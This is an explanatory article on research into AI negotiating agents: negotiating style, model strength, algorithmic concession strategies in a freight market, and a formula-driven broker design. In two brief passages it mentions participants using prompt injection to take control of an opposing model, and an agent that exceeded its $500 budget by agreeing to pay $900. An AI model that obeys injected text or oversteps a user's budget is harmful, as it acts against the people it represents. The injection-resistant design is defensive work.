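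Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues studied negotiating style rather than concession curves. In their competition, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to multi-issue contracts, according to MIT Sloan. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Positive language, thanks and questions were associated with more and better deals. Longer conversations, which were more common with dominant agents, were associated with impasse.

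These are correlations, and a long conversation may result from disagreement rather than cause it. The results are compatible with the Yale team's findings, because an agent can thank its opponent for an offer without lowering its own demand. Some participants used tactics that work only on software, such as prompt injection, in which a message contains text meant to take control of the other model.

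### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In Liang and Xu's summary, stronger agents sold for more and bought for less.

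Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open floor. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. The market's shortcomings came mainly from the agents' incomplete information about their owners, rather than from how they traded.

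That result depends on which instructions Anthropic varied. In Liang and Xu's experiment, changing the stated cost of delay moved the buyer's share by about 30 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the models. Instructions about what the agent should maximise may matter more than instructions about its manner. The prompt-writing competition cannot settle the question, because it was designed to compare prompts.

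Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations. It can cost a buyer far more when an agent exceeds its budget. One agent with a budget of $500 agreed to buy an iPhone for $900. An agent that follows a concession formula cannot make this mistake, since its offers stop at its reservation value.

### Nine kinds of agent in one market

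*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) directly compares formulas, search, optimisation and learning in a simulated freight market. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once, over price alone, and each side has six turns. An agent that takes back a concession forfeits that negotiation.

A matching procedure then pairs shippers, who prefer the lowest agreed price, with carriers, who prefer the highest. It pairs them so that no shipper and carrier who have agreed on a price would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A carrier can therefore negotiate a good price and still lose the shipper to a cheaper rival.

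The nine agents worked as follows:

| Agent | How it chooses offers |
|---|---|
| R | Follows a fixed concession rule |
| RV | Uses the same rule, but weighs accepting now against continuing |
| IS | Samples possible opponent limits and tests several offers against them |
| OPT | Maximises the expected value of its next offer |
| OPT2 | Does the same with a forecast of the opponent's offers |
| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers |
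| ML2 | Also learns when to accept |
| RL | Learned by reinforcement in isolated negotiations |
| RL2 | Learned by reinforcement in competition with rivals |

The balanced market had all nine agents on both sides and ran for 400 negotiations. In the two scarcity conditions, one side was missing two agents, and the missing pair rotated through all 36 possible pairs over 432 negotiations. The next table shows the carriers' average margin in dollars above the route's reference price. An unmatched carrier scores 0.

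| Carrier | Balanced | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 99 | 112 | 65 |
| RL | 90 | 142 | 41 |
| OPT2 | 84 | 114 | 64 |
| OPT | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| IS | 71 | 115 | 31 |
| ML | 46 | 61 | 60 |
| RL2 | 29 | 36 | 36 |
| RV | −22 | 0 | −40 |
| R | −46 | −19 | −62 |

The top four in the balanced market were statistically tied. RL earned the most when carriers were scarce, but when carriers had to compete for shippers, the share of negotiations in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. It had never trained against a rival that could undercut it. RL2 had trained against rivals and almost always found a partner, but at poor prices. The researchers traced the poor prices to an input about its other negotiations that stayed constant in training, so RL2 never learned to use it.

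The carrier ranking did not hold for shippers. In the balanced market, eight of the nine shippers earned average profits of $1,039 to $1,125. OPT2 and ML2, which were among the best carriers, ranked seventh and eighth as shippers. When carriers were scarce, no difference between shippers was statistically significant.

R behaves like a Conceder, although the paper describes it as starting slowly. Its minimum acceptable price falls in proportion to (1 − t/T)², so it has given up 75% of the range by the halfway point. Each reduction in its own offers is also half the size of the one before. R's poor results as a carrier are therefore not evidence against firm concession curves.

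De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then tested nine open-weight language models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 7B and 72B; and DeepSeek-R1 at 1.5B, 7B and 70B. Each model played 40 negotiations in each role, with R, OPT2 and ML2 as rivals on its own side. In 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 and won none. The table covers the rivals and the larger models.

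| Agent | Matched as carrier | Carrier's margin | Matched as shipper | Shipper's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | $69 | 99% | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | $64 | 100% | $1,149 |
| R | 100% | −$61 | 100% | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
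| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | $0 | 3% | $4 |

As carriers, the 7B and 8B models nearly always found a partner, but at prices well below the reference. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest profit of any shipper, although its lead was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed because it ran on a single graphics card and exceeded the 90-second limit on almost every reply.

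Other failures were also unrelated to how the models conceded. DeepSeek-R1 7B forfeited one negotiation because it attached a price to an acceptance three times in a row, which the software did not allow. Four models beat R as carriers, but two of them, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B, did so largely because a missed match scores 0, which was higher than R's negative average.

These results provide little evidence about the strongest current models. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers gave each a single prompt without trying to improve it.

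### Letting a formula set the price

A developer can also prevent the language model from setting the price. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* describes a freight broker whose software calculates every offer with a formula. If the system uses a language model, the model only converts figures into messages and messages into figures. The carrier's text never reaches the pricing formula, so a prompt injection cannot change the offer.

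The system starts from the 1998 polynomial curve and raises the broker's offer from a floor price to a target price. It sets β from the spread s, the gap between the two as a share of the floor:

β = c/(100s)

With c = 3, a spread of 1% gives β = 3, and the broker concedes early to secure a truck. A spread of 9% gives β = 1/3, and the broker holds firm because it has more to gain.

The target can change during the talks as market prices move, which changes both the range and β. Suppose the floor is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The spread is 3%, so β is 1 and the broker offers $2,018 in round 3. Then the target rises to $2,180. The spread is now 9%, β falls to 1/3, and the new curve gives $2,011.52 in round 4, so the broker would lower its offer just after its target rose.

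The system avoids this by giving the curve its own clock:

1. It expresses the last offer as a share of the new range, here 18/180 = 0.1.
2. It finds the point on the new curve where the broker would have conceded that share. This is position 4.64 out of 10.
3. It rounds up to position 5 and offers $2,022.50 in round 4.
4. It moves one position along the curve in each later round, so the next offer is $2,038.88, and stops at the target.

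Offers never fall, because the exact position on the curve reproduces the last offer, rounding up can only move the broker further along the curve, and the curve never goes down. If the target drops below what the broker has already offered, the broker repeats its last offer.

The researchers tested this rule in 105,000 simulated negotiations with changing targets. Savings are the share of its price range that the broker keeps. The fourth column multiplies savings by the agreement rate, so failed negotiations count as zero savings.

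| Strategy | Agreement rate | Savings per deal | Savings with failures as 0 | Withdrawn concessions per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Linear (β = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Conceder (β = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional extra concessions | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.46 | 0 |
| β from the spread | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.45 | 0 |

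The new formula's guarantee held, but the formula did not produce better deals on average. The paper reports that the formula's 68.4% agreement rate on narrow spreads was the highest of all the strategies, but the fixed Conceder reached 72.3%, and the Conceder's results hardly varied with the spread. The formula's main benefit is that the broker never appears to bargain in bad faith. The tests could not measure the value of this benefit because most of the simulated carriers followed their own curves and did not punish a withdrawn offer.

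In a smaller comparison, the language model GPT-OSS 20B chose the broker's prices itself:

| Broker | Agreement rate | Savings per deal | Withdrawn concessions per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.6% | 0.642 | 2.64 |
| β from the spread | 64.4% | 0.690 | 0 |

With failures counted as 0, the two were almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.44. Against stubborn carriers, the model reached a deal in 33% of cases, compared with 4% for the formula. Its prompt included instructions to concede faster near the deadline and, in the last two or three rounds, to accept any price up to the target. The formula had no such rule. The prompt did not forbid withdrawing concessions, so the last column does not show whether the model could have followed such an instruction.

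The researchers also used GPT-OSS 20B to play the carriers. When prompted to act as a hardliner, it reached a deal with the formula in 53% of negotiations, compared with 4% for the scripted hardliner. The prompt allowed larger concessions in later rounds, which probably explains some of the difference. When it played a carrier that waits for the deadline, it reached a deal in 72% of negotiations, compared with 100% for the script.

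### Price or several issues

Most of this evidence, including the house sale, the Yale team's experiment and both freight studies, comes from bargaining over price alone. Liang and Xu's contract has two terms, a quantity that determines the total profit and a payment that divides it. The models' high joint profits therefore show that they usually found a good quantity, but don't show whether they could trade an issue they cared little about for one they valued more.

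The prompt-writing competition included multi-issue contracts. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, warm agents created more value in negotiations where both sides could gain from trades. At least some of these agents must therefore have done better than splitting every issue evenly, but this does not show whether they compared issue weights or found good deals by asking questions. The Yale team cites an earlier study of multi-issue negotiations, by Davidson and colleagues (2024), in which models often accepted offers that were plainly worse than an available alternative.

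Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ask whether models find trades or fall back on even splits. The two models they tested reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials when they could converse freely, and both reached 100% when they had to use a fixed format for offers. But agreement rates don't measure how good the trades were, because an even split of both issues in the running example counts as an agreement just as the best trade does.

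The freight formula's designers want to extend it to pickup windows, waiting charges and payment terms. Applying the ban on withdrawn concessions to each issue separately would block useful trades. For example, the buyer's trade-off from p = d = 0.3 to p = 0, d = 1 takes back a price concession in return for accepting later delivery. To allow such trades, the ban would have to apply to the value of the whole offer.
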